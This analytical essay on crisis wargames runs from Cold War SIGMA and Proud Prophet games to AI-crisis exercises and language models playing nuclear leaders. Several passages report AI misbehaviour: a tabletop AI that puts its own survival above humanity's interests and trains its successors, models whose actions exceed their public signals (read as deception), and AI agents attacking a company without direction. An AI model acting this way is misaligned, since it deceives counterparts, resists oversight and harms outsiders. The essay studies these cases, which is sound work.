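The second plan is much more vulnerable to bad judgement. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found them overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. If the evidence supports a 50 per cent chance of an attack and officials put it at 75, they will strike when they should not. They should disconnect the data centre at either probability, so the same error does not affect that decision. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements, so a two-hour exercise could include it.

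## Who plays: officials, stand-ins, company leaders and language models

Most players in a crisis game stand in for somebody else. In Cold War games, colonels played cabinet members and Americans played Soviet leaders. In recent exercises, volunteers have played runaway AI systems, and language models have played heads of government. A game records what its players did, so if officials in a game make the mistake of striking on weak evidence, a president might not do the same.

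### Senior officials and their staffs

Senior officials had little time for games, so in SIGMA I-64 and II-65 they only reviewed what lower-ranking players had done. Reviewing was easier than playing because the officials already knew how each move had turned out and did not have to commit to any.

In II-64, action groups briefed senior policy groups. This was closer to real government, where cabinet members usually choose among options that their staff have prepared, but it makes it hard to tell whose behaviour the game recorded. When Blue mined the harbour at Haiphong, its seniors may have wanted to do so from the start, or they may have picked the least bad option on their staff's list.

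After I-66, the two levels held separate critiques. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* includes a transcript of the senior discussion but only extracts from the action-level one. Historians can therefore follow the seniors' views more fully than their staffs' views, though the staffs may have been better placed to notice an order that nobody could carry out.

RAND's AI exercises mostly give players roles more senior than their own jobs. Shamir and colleagues had senior officials play cabinet members, and in the American runs analysts often played them. A civil servant knows a minister's arguments well but does not have to win the next election or keep a party together. Such players may give too little weight to public anger, or recommend a sensible measure that no politician would defend on television. Proud Prophet avoided this problem by having Weinberger make decisions through a stand-in, though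 few secretaries of defense would give a game that much time.

### Whether rank changes the result

The best evidence on rank is Pauly's finding that senior players were much more cautious about nuclear weapons than Stanford undergraduates in similar games of the 1960s. But the officials were also older, knew more about the weapons and played in front of colleagues whose respect they needed. Students had less at stake if they started a nuclear war in the game. Governments may also promote people who are already cautious, in which case the officials' caution didn't come from experience in office.

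Measuring the effect of rank would take many more games than the 26 Pauly had. Players used nuclear weapons in about 8 per cent of those games. If students did so in a hypothetical 30 per cent, organisers would need about 46 games with each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

RAND has held enough AI sessions with players of widely different rank to attempt a comparison between ranks. But it would have to keep the scenario fixed, which it did not quite do in Robot Insurgency, and group players by rank.

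*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that former senior national security officials joined some of RAND's six Cyber Surprise sessions. Several players wanted to use American access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the Chinese AI model. There is no breakdown by rank, so readers cannot tell whether the former officials led these calls for action or argued against them.

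Seniority may also be less useful in an AI crisis. Many officials in the Berlin games had dealt with the Soviet Union for most of their careers, but no official has that much experience with AGI. A thirty-year-old engineer may understand the AI system better than anyone else at the table but not know how a foreign government would react to an attack on it.

### Americans as Moscow, Hanoi and Beijing

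Cold War organisers could not invite Soviet leaders to play themselves, so they looked for Americans who could imitate adversary leaders. These included RAND's country specialists and Harry Rowen, who played Ho Chi Minh. SIGMA II-64 had no China team, so no player was concerned only with China's interests, even though Blue was planning attacks on Chinese territory when the game ended.

An American playing Red may think like Blue without anyone noticing. Blue will find such an opponent easy to understand and may mistake that for realism. In the Berlin games, officials who expected the Soviets to be cautious faced a Red team drawn from their own circles. When Red held back, its restraint matched what both teams already expected. The Soviets may well have been cautious, but Red's restraint could not confirm it.

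In Proud Prophet, Red followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. This left players less room to improvise in an American way, but any mistake in the experts' understanding carried over into Red's moves.

Forecasts like those Bloomfield's teams wrote before each move offer a rough check on whether Red plays too much like Blue. If Blue's officials predict nine out of ten of Red's moves but only half of the real government's, Red is probably too much like Blue. If they predict few of Red's moves, that is only weak evidence that Red is realistic, since a Red team can also surprise Blue by playing badly.

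Americans who play Beijing in an AI crisis game have to guess what Chinese leaders believe about AGI as well as what they want. A player who thinks the first country to build AGI will dominate the world is likely to give Beijing the same belief and race to build it. One who thinks AI will spread slowly through the economy will play a patient Beijing. Blue might then attribute the difference in Beijing's behavior to Chinese strategy, when it came from two American players' opinions about technology.

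### Companies with a team of their own

During the Cold War, the superpowers' governments owned the weapons they bargained over, but in an AI crisis a private company may own the system at issue. RAND's standard exercise has no company team, so the prepared scenario determines what the company does. Other designers have players represent companies.

Intelligence Rising is a board game about the race to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. With more players, organisers can add Google or another company. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened version. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to shorten it further had failed. He and his colleagues also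 built an online version but found games around a table more instructive.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their 2024 paper on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years. They concluded that races between developers were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. The interests of companies and their governments were hard to reconcile, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of the race.

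These patterns are experienced people's observations, which are weaker evidence than a count of how many games ended in a race or an agreement. Facilitators remember dramatic games best, and some had helped write the rules. If the rules reward a team for developing a technology first, players will race, so the race is mainly evidence that they understood the rules. The finding about agreements is more informative, because players had to negotiate them and then decide whether to keep them.

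Giving a company its own team changes the bargaining. A president who promises Beijing a pause in training has to get the company to stop, by law, payment or persuasion. The company may know more than the president about what its model can do, and it can exaggerate to win support or play down a danger to avoid regulation. It can also take steps its government cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. Beijing could pressure the company by threatening its sales or suppliers, without making any demand of Washington.

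Every additional party makes an agreement easier to break. If two governments are each 90 per cent likely to keep a promise, and their decisions are independent, both will keep it with a probability of:

0.9² = 0.81

If the agreement also needs three companies that are equally reliable, the probability falls:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If a government can compel its companies to comply, the figure moves back towards 81 per cent. When a game leaves companies out, its designers either assume that governments have this power or let Control decide whether they do.

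An ally is the nearest Cold War equivalent to an AI company. South Vietnam's government could collapse, refuse a plan or draw Washington into a wider war, and Blue, the US team, could not simply give it orders. If Control, the team running the game, also played the AI company, it could end up having the company do whatever the scenario needed, as happened with the wavering country in RAND's South Flank game.

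The US Army invited real executives to its exercise. An executive who plays a company in front of military customers has a strong reason to look cooperative, so somebody with no job at stake may be more willing to play a company that refuses the president.

In RAND's Societal Warfare sessions, the players represented the government, but much of what they wanted depended on companies. Predd and colleagues recommend that officials form partnerships with AI developers before a crisis and learn more about their most advanced work. The researchers also want companies to make credible commitments on safety. A company team could have told the officials what it would demand in return.

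### A person who plays the machine

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, has built an exercise in which one participant plays the AI systems. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a session announcement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a game that begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Other participants play the US government, China, the company's leaders, its safety team, and the press and public.

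The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else and rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. The job is much like Control's. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. A session of three to four hours therefore allows six to eight turns if no time is spent on explanations. That is six months to two years of game time, whereas SIGMA players spent days on a few months.

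In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI for an afternoon. He first rolled dice to determine its values. The AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. It became more capable each round, including at training its successors.

Rolling dice to set the AI's values is sensible because nobody knows what they would be. An American who plays Moscow can draw on decades of Soviet behaviour, but experts have no comparable record for an AI more capable than any that exists. If the organisers chose its values, every session would repeat their opinion. With dice, the organisers still set the odds, but some groups face a dangerous AI and others a well-meaning one, so players who trust it are not always wrong.

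Dice cannot make the person playing the AI cleverer, and Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably think of better plans than his. A human player will therefore tend to make the AI too weak, while a facilitator who compensates with generous rulings may make it too strong. This problem is worst late in the game, when the AI is supposed to be far more capable than anyone in the room and its moves matter most. An AI that behaves like a clever, impatient person is probably more realistic in the opening turns.

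The other roles can also determine the outcome. One person played two variants of the exercise. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government had those qualities and also regarded American dominance as unacceptable. Beijing had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and willing to take the risk. It could not win over even economic partners such as Brazil, and the AIs won easily.

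Each variant was played only once, and players thought a bolder China might have done better in the second. The contrast still suggests that a worried government in the leading country has more power to stop a race than an equally worried one in the country behind. It also shows how much the outcome depends on the roles the organisers write. Players told to expect a competent, frightened president will probably reach an agreement, even if the real president is neither competent nor frightened.

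### Language models on both sides

Researchers have also replaced the human players with language models. Payne's study *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises two experiments from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and that the scenario's framing strongly affected their choices.

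Payne, a strategist at King's College London, wanted longer games in which players could build and lose a reputation. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options based on Kahn's ladder, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the options without their numerical ranks. Occasionally, an accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

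Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table shows how often it reached each level.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, or went further | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14%, both times by accident | 7% |
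| Turns on which its action matched its signal | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Made a concession | Never | Never | Never |

These percentages imply that at least one side used nuclear weapons in 16 or more of the 21 games. In Pauly's sample, human players used them in two of 26 games. Both models made nuclear threats or went further in 95 per cent of games, but that figure does not measure nuclear use.

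None of the models chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Their mildest choice, returning to the starting line, made up about 7 per cent of the total. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Human players have been more flexible. In RAND's South Flank game, for example, Red told Control that it would accept Blue's terms.

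When little was at stake, Claude's signals matched its actions 84 per cent of the time. When the stakes were higher, it usually did more than it had announced, which Payne interprets as deliberate deception. But accidents can also create a gap between any model's signal and its action. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn and chose it, but an accident turned it into all-out war. The turn-by-turn record therefore shows a gap, even though the model's choice matched its signal. Accidents were too rare to explain most of Claude's gaps.

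### Why the models do not stand in for leaders

No human leaders played Payne's game, so nobody knows how often they would have used nuclear weapons in it. His scenarios included fear of a first strike and the possible fall of a regime, while some of Pauly's games hardly raised the question of nuclear use. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions that Payne's results cannot be extrapolated to the real world, partly because the scenarios were extreme. It also suggests that the developers' top models might have behaved differently.

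The instructions gave the models characters to play. One leader was supposed to be unpredictable, and Gemini repeatedly described its own unpredictability as a tool. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", but the role called for some of that behavior. The models have also probably learned from many texts on nuclear strategy. When they reason like Schelling, they may be repeating his ideas, which would be poor evidence that leaders think that way.

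Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons as one of the six sides it played without a deadline and as all eight it played with one. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the story, because they came with particular scenarios.

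A known last turn can make a reckless gamble look free. Take a player who is certain to lose when time runs out but has a 30 per cent chance of winning through a nuclear strike. If a failed strike counts as an ordinary defeat, worth 0, and a win is worth 1, the strike is worth 0.3 and the player should try it. If failure means a nuclear war ten times as bad as winning is good, the value becomes:

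0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 10 = −6.7

The player should then accept defeat. Unlike the model, whose game ends at the deadline, a real leader would have to live in the country that remained.

The games between copies of the same model are an extreme case of Red thinking like Blue. Claude's game against itself reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while GPT-5.2's lasted all 40 turns. An organiser who used only GPT-5.2 might have concluded that such crises last a long time without a quick victory. But GPT-5.2 lost all three games it played against Claude without a deadline. It consistently predicted more restraint than its opponents showed, and it attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signalled to poor self-control. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was projecting its own reasoning onto its opponent.

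These results are more useful as evidence about the models. Officials who ask a language model for advice in a crisis need to know that it may recommend restraint in an open-ended situation and a nuclear strike under a deadline. A test that used only one kind of scenario would miss this difference. Developers replace their models often, so somebody would have to repeat the test for each new one.

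Some organisers want a model to play only the adversary. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University set NATO defence attachés against an AI adversary in an imagined Arctic crisis. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) explains that the exercise was meant to test whether an off-the-shelf system, with a little extra prompting and preparation, could credibly simulate a state, not to test the attachés' own decisions.

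Attachés can recognise a move that no government would make, but an opponent they find credible may still be inaccurate. A model's portrayal of a foreign government is based on what people have written about it, and its users may have read the same books. Two RAND researchers quoted in Military Times' *Army Southern European Task Force, Africa turns to AI for wargaming* (2025) warn that having AI "impersonate" an enemy decision-maker risks "a dangerous mirage of knowledge". They see more promise in using AI to extend what human organisers can do. The Army staff in that article used AI to search data and answer questions about doctrine, and also considered how to practise working without it.

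Language models let organisers repeat a game many times, as RAND's mathematicians wanted to do in the 1950s, without reducing politics to a table of payoffs. An organiser could run a scenario a hundred times overnight to find a rule that players can exploit or a briefing that gives away the answer, then invite people to play the corrected version. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes the AI Futures Project's plans for an online exercise that could eventually reach millions of people, with language models playing the characters around each human. A deal with Beijing in that game would show a player what one company's model accepts, which may differ from what the Chinese government would accept.

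## How the games compared with real crises

Researchers can check a crisis game against reality only if a similar crisis later happens. The SIGMA games offer the best chance to make this comparison, because the United States soon fought the war its officials had simulated.

### SIGMA and the Vietnam War

According to the Hoover Institution (2024), the SIGMA games accurately predicted the dates when America would start bombing and land Marines at Da Nang, the size of the eventual force, and the discontent at home. The claim about the Marines is roughly right. The table lists it alongside other events from the two 1964 games.

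| In the game | In the war | Origin in the game |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy captures an American airman by 15 June 1964 | Communist forces in Laos captured a Navy pilot on 6 June 1964 | Scenario |
| Marines land on 26 February 1965 | They landed on 8 March 1965 | Scenario |
| General Khanh loses power in Saigon on 1 April 1965 | He fled the country in February 1965 | Scenario |
| The Viet Cong shell airfields in spring 1965 | They began in November 1964 | Red's move |
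| The North endures the bombing and keeps sending troops south | It did so through more than three years of sustained bombing | Red's move |
| Blue mines Haiphong in spring 1965 | The United States mined it in May 1972 | Blue's move |
| Blue calls up large reserves | Johnson refused a large call-up in 1965 and relied on the draft | Blue's move |
| The enemy overruns an American battalion in Laos | South Vietnamese troops suffered heavy losses there in 1971 | Play |
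| American troops face a Chinese division in Laos | Chinese troops helped to defend North Vietnam but never fought American ground forces | Play |

If a hit requires the same side to do the same thing within a month of the game's date, only the airman, the Marines and the North's endurance qualify, which is three of these nine events. If something similar at any point in the war is enough, seven qualify, including the mining of Haiphong, which came seven years late, and a South Vietnamese defeat in Laos. Either score would be lower if the list included SIGMA II-66, which started from the premise that the war would dwindle into a communist defeat.

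The staff must have written the airman, the Marines and Khanh's fall into the scenario before any player made a move, because all three events come before the opening of their game. The staff worked for the Joint Chiefs, who were already planning such operations. Harold Ford notes in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, a history he wrote for the CIA, that by June 1964 the Chiefs had approved a plan for air strikes on the North within 72 hours and a full air offensive within 30 days. A scenario writer who had Marines arriving to protect American aircraft may have known how Pentagon officials were thinking.

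Luck could also explain a near match. If the landing was equally likely on any day of the year after the game, a single guess would fall within ten days of it about 6 per cent of the time. But a scenario full of dated events contains many guesses. With 20 of them, the chance that at least one comes that close is:

1 − (1 − 21/365)²⁰ ≈ 0.69

Khanh's fall was a safer guess. Ford counts seven successive governments in Saigon during 1964, although Khanh survived several of the changes.

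Red's behaviour is better evidence, because the Pentagon did not write Hanoi's plans. On 1 November 1964, about six weeks after SIGMA II-64 ended, the Viet Cong attacked the airfield at Bien Hoa near Saigon, destroying five American bombers and damaging eight.

The games also reached a position like the one Washington later faced. Ford, who was present at SIGMA I-64, recalls that it ended inconclusively, contrary to accounts in which the communists won. The North had been hit hard but was still increasing its pressure on the South. Blue could widen the war and risk bringing in China, or begin to withdraw and lose credibility. Johnson faced a similar choice in early 1968, when his generals asked for about 206,000 more troops and he cut back the bombing instead.

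However, officials could foresee this without a game. Robert Johnson's study group reported on 19 March 1964, according to Ford, before either of that year's SIGMA games, and Ford's account of its work mentions no game. The group concluded in about two weeks that Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its factories, and would respond to escalation by escalating. It also warned that Washington might have trouble finding "a graceful way out". Intelligence officers later sat on several of the SIGMA I-64 teams. The game's prediction may have been right mainly because some of the players already expected that outcome.

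### Why SIGMA changed so little

According to Schneider and Ganz, George Ball, the under secretary of state, and John McCone, the director of the CIA, both recorded that the games had weakened their confidence in bombing. Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why they were considering air attacks after a game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". In October 1964 he set out his doubts in a 67-page paper. Ford repeats a historian's account that McNamara was shocked to see such thoughts on paper, and that Rusk and Bundy dismissed them as a distraction from how to win.

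McCone drew a different lesson than Ball did. By late 1964 he wanted any bombing to be sudden and heavy, for its shock effect, and in April 1965 he wrote that the planned strikes were too modest to threaten anything vital to Hanoi. Both men could point to games in which gradual bombing had failed. But SIGMA II-64 gave McCone less support, because Blue had destroyed every target on its list and Red had still held out.

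At the critique on the last day of SIGMA I-64, LeMay furiously charged that the game had been rigged. Bundy and McNamara also attacked the games as useless and biased. McNamara thought they emphasized human emotions too much and rational calculations of damage too little. Schneider explains in the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play* that supporters of gradual escalation disliked the results as much as LeMay did, so neither camp had a reason to defend them. Anyone who disliked an outcome could also blame Control's rulings.

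Two CIA officers who had taken part in SIGMA I-64 agreed with its outcome but found much of the play unrealistic. In a private memo to McCone a week after the game, they wrote that other players had casually assumed that attacks on the North would weaken the insurgency or make Hanoi call it off. They wrote that these players had also badly underestimated how Congress, the American public and other countries would react. Ford knows of no response to the memo.

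Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to Johnson. Even if Johnson had seen them, they might have made no difference. Between June 1964 and June 1965 the intelligence agencies produced about 12 formal estimates on Vietnam, eight of them on probable reactions to American actions, and Ford thinks these had little influence. He blames officials' faith in air power, their ignorance of Vietnamese history and a habit of softening bad news as it moved up. Officials also asked some questions too late. In March 1964 the government adopted the "domino" theory that most of Southeast Asia would probably fall or give way if South Vietnam did. Johnson did not ask intelligence analysts about the theory until June, and they largely rejected it.

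Officials ignored pessimistic advice of every kind, so the form of the games was probably not the reason they ignored the games. Johnson may even have accepted the warnings and gone ahead with the war anyway. At Hoover's 2024 event, the historian Mark Moyar argued that Johnson expected the war to be awful and the alternative to be much worse.

Suppose losing South Vietnam would do 100 units of harm, and fighting for it would do another 30 whether or not the war succeeded. Fighting is then the better choice as long as the chance of failure is below 70 per cent. If a game had raised a president's estimate of that chance from 40 to 60 per cent, he would have learned a great deal, but his decision would have stayed the same.

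### Berlin and Cuba

Players in the Berlin games faced a Soviet seizure of the city, which never happened. In August 1961 the East Germans instead built a wall around West Berlin and left the Western garrisons alone. The Hoover Institution dates the two games it has catalogued to September and early October, so officials played them while the wall was already going up.

About four weeks after the second game, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie for some 16 hours, then pulled back without firing. Leaders on both sides thus kept to the same rule as the players, that American and Soviet soldiers must not shoot at each other. This match is unsurprising, because the players came from the departments advising Kennedy on the actual crisis.

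Leaders were also cautious during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that several advisers wanted, and he did not retaliate when a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2. Khrushchev turned ships around and then withdrew the missiles from Cuba. Both leaders behaved much like the players in RAND's social science games and very unlike those in the mathematicians' games, whom *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* describes as "quick to launch nuclear weapons".

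Yet the leaders' caution did not make the crisis safe. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model it as brinkmanship, which means deliberately creating a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Judging by their numbers, it came "very close to the proverbial brink".

Much of the danger in the Cuban missile crisis came from people far below the leaders. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's approval, and a Soviet submarine captain reportedly considered using a nuclear torpedo while American ships were trying to force him to the surface. Several such incidents can add up to a serious risk of nuclear war, even if neither leader would ever order an attack. Crisis games usually don't include roles such as submarine captain, so players' restraint is much better evidence of what leaders want than of how dangerous a crisis is.

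The Cuban missile crisis also influenced later games. Schneider says SIGMA players often referred back to what they thought they had learned from it. Pressure short of war had worked on Khrushchev in under two weeks, which may have encouraged Blue to expect the same from Hanoi.

### Proud Prophet and the 1983 war scare

NATO held its Able Archer exercise five months after Proud Prophet. The fullest evidence on how Moscow reacted is a 1990 American intelligence review based on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the review in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a 12-year effort to have it released.

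Parts of the exercise could have looked like preparation for war. As part of a larger series of manoeuvres, 19,000 American soldiers flew to Europe under radio silence, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviets and their allies flew more than 36 intelligence flights and used helicopters to move nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them. They also stopped all other military flights for a week, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

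Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of this unusual alert and decided not to raise the alert level of Western forces. The reviewers called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him what changes in Soviet thinking might explain the alert.

The scare supports the best-known line of the Proud Prophet report, that a signal can seem clear to its sender but baffle the other side. NATO knew it was only practising, and American analysts assumed that Soviet leaders would know this too. The reviewers considered that assumption an "especially grave error".

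In November 1983 Perroots did not respond to the alert, and it passed, whereas the teams in Proud Prophet kept answering each other's moves until the war became general. Games probably produce too little of this sort of inaction, because people come to them to make moves. The circumstances were also very different, since the teams misread each other during a war and the real governments did so in peacetime.

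Historians still disagree about 1983, so it is also an uncertain case to measure a game against. The American estimate of 1984 held that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, but the reviewers called that estimate overconfident. Most of the evidence from intercepted messages remains secret.

### The argument at RAND in 1964

The dispute at RAND between Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones was partly about whether a game can count as evidence if it matches a real crisis. The blog A Horse of Peas (2007) quotes the dispute at length.

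Levine doubted that games yield knowledge. He thought that playing through a plausible scenario makes it feel probable, because the players have experienced that future and none of the alternatives. He objected to the "ersatz history" of the scenarios and the "ersatz people" who stood in for real leaders. He also warned that if a report words a game's result like a policy conclusion, people will probably read it as one, even when the result has no value as evidence.

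Schelling replied that two teams in a game can misunderstand, bluff and intimidate each other in ways that a single person, or one team working together, cannot reproduce. He reserved the word "game" for exercises with at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows what the other is planning. He compared a planner who has designed a signal to an artist who has hidden a face in a drawing. The artist cannot stop seeing the face, so the only way to learn how hard it is to find is to show the drawing to someone else. The planner likewise has to test the signal on someone who doesn't already know what it means.

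Schelling later made the point more sharply, saying that nobody can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) traces the remark to a 1987 essay. An opponent can think of some of those things.

Jones defended the invented history. He suggested starting with today's newspapers and adding only future equipment, since quarrels such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus tend to last. That quarrel did last, and Turkey invaded Cyprus ten years later. But predicting that a quarrel will last is easier than predicting who will do what.

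SIGMA fits Levine's warning in an unexpected way, because officials made too little of the results in 1964 and people began to cite them as prophecy only decades later. Schelling's argument still holds, since he claimed that games bring up possibilities, and most of Levine's objections concern how much weight to give those possibilities afterwards. They still disagreed on an important point, because Levine thought that players so unlike real leaders would produce biased ideas as well as unreliable forecasts. RAND's AI exercises are not games by Schelling's definition, since they have only one centre of decision.

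After three decades of running games, William Jones agreed with Levine that games do not reliably predict outcomes in detail, and wrote in *On Free-Form Gaming* (1985) that their findings are only suggestive. His advice to umpires helps explain why. He wrote that Control should choose developments that are plausible and useful to the study, even if they are not the most likely, rather than leave them to chance. An event can therefore occur in a game because Control wanted to see how players would handle it. Robert Specht took a similar view in a 1957 RAND memo quoted in Real Life's *Command and Control*. He thought games were valuable for teaching players to consider all their resources, not for predicting the future.

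### Attempts to measure and repeat

Mandel tested a different claim in 1977, that games improve decision-making. He used records of RAND and MIT games, student games at Yale, and his experience directing two games as a CIA intern. He concluded that gaming does improve decision-making in crises. However, he measured the change between periods of the same game. Some CIA analysts told him they had noticed an improvement, but his data included no decisions from real crises, so the benefit may not have outlasted the game.

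At Yale he repeated a CIA game about islands that China and Vietnam both claimed, and students with expert knowledge gave similar results to students without it. He inferred that organisers may not always need professionals. Pauly later found that officials were much more cautious than students about nuclear weapons. These findings could both be right if experience matters more in decisions about starting a nuclear war than in disputes over islands.

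Either kind of comparison can isolate a cause only if the organisers control what changes between games. Niblack and Kanter designed their 1990 game so that they could record play, change one variable and run it again. They could remove the hotline between two governments, for example, and see whether the crisis became more violent. They offered only tentative hypotheses about superpower crises. Jones had already explained why such reruns are hard to interpret. Returning players remember the first run and new players bring different opinions, so the missing hotline may not be the reason a second run turns out worse.

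Organisers can make a fair comparison by randomly assigning many teams to each version of a game, as in the later Hoover experiment with 115 teams. But those teams had no opponent, so the experiment lacked the interaction that Schelling thought was the reason to play.

### What a single game can support

War on the Rocks distinguishes exploratory games, which examine a new problem, from games designed for repeated play. Most of the Cold War games were exploratory, and a single exploratory game can support some claims much better than others.

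| Claim | Example | Support from one game |
|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | Insurgents can answer air raids by shelling airfields | Good, if experts agree that it could be done |
| Something surprised the planners | Red does what Blue had not expected | Good, if Blue wrote down its forecast beforehand |
| A plan has a flaw | Blue runs out of targets and Red has not yielded | Good, because others can look for the flaw in the plan itself |
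| Something happens often | Bombing usually fails to coerce | Almost none |
| Something will happen | Marines will land in February | Almost none |

People can check the claims in the first three rows without trusting the game. Once Red has shelled an airfield, an officer can work out how far mortars reach and how many guards the base has. These checks matter because, as Rubel (2022) argues, players gain knowledge from a game whatever its purpose, and they can pick up errors along with it.

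Claims about how often something happens can't be checked this way. If bombing fails in the only game played, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent.

A series of games can provide stronger evidence than a single game. Jones recommended having experts confirm that a development could really occur, then counting how often it recurs across games on the same subject. By that test, SIGMA's findings on bombing are stronger than those of any one game, although the SIGMA games shared a staff and some players. Because Proud Prophet was a single game, it cannot show how often a limited nuclear war would spread, though it can show that NATO's plan lacked a good answer if Red kept fighting.

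### Robot Insurgency and the incidents of 2026

RAND began running Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 and sets its AI scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead. The incidents of mid-2026 fall within the period players were asked to imagine, so they allow a first, weak check of the game against real events.

| | Robot Insurgency | The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | AI agents that no government directed | AI agents that no government directed |
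| Time to trace it | About a week | Nine days from the start of the attack |
| Target | Vehicles, robots, water and power | A company that hosts AI models |
| Deaths | 26 | None reported |
| Origin of the agents | Unknown | OpenAI, which could examine their records |

The scenario resembles the incident in the first two rows of the table and differs from it in the rest. The broad claim that AI agents would attack outsiders without a government's orders, and that tracing them would take days, has come true. The exercise's title makes a narrower claim, of an insurgency by machines, which has not come true.

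Even the broad match says more about RAND's designers than about the players, for the same reason as SIGMA's landing of the Marines. The attack and the week's delay were both in the script. RAND had also run nine scenarios by October 2025. If each had a 15 per cent chance of loosely resembling something in the next year's news, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.77

RAND could make later comparisons with real crises stricter by publishing, before it first runs a scenario, which events would count as a match and by what date they would have to occur.

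The players' requests are a slightly better test because they came out of the players' own discussion. The players wanted a private channel to Beijing, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to create one for AI incidents. The players had probably identified a real need, although hotlines are an old idea and officials could easily have thought of one on their own. The players' more drastic advice, such as moving first in the Taiwan Strait if China seemed to be responsible, remains untested because no government in July 2026 had to choose a response while an unidentified attacker was killing its citizens.
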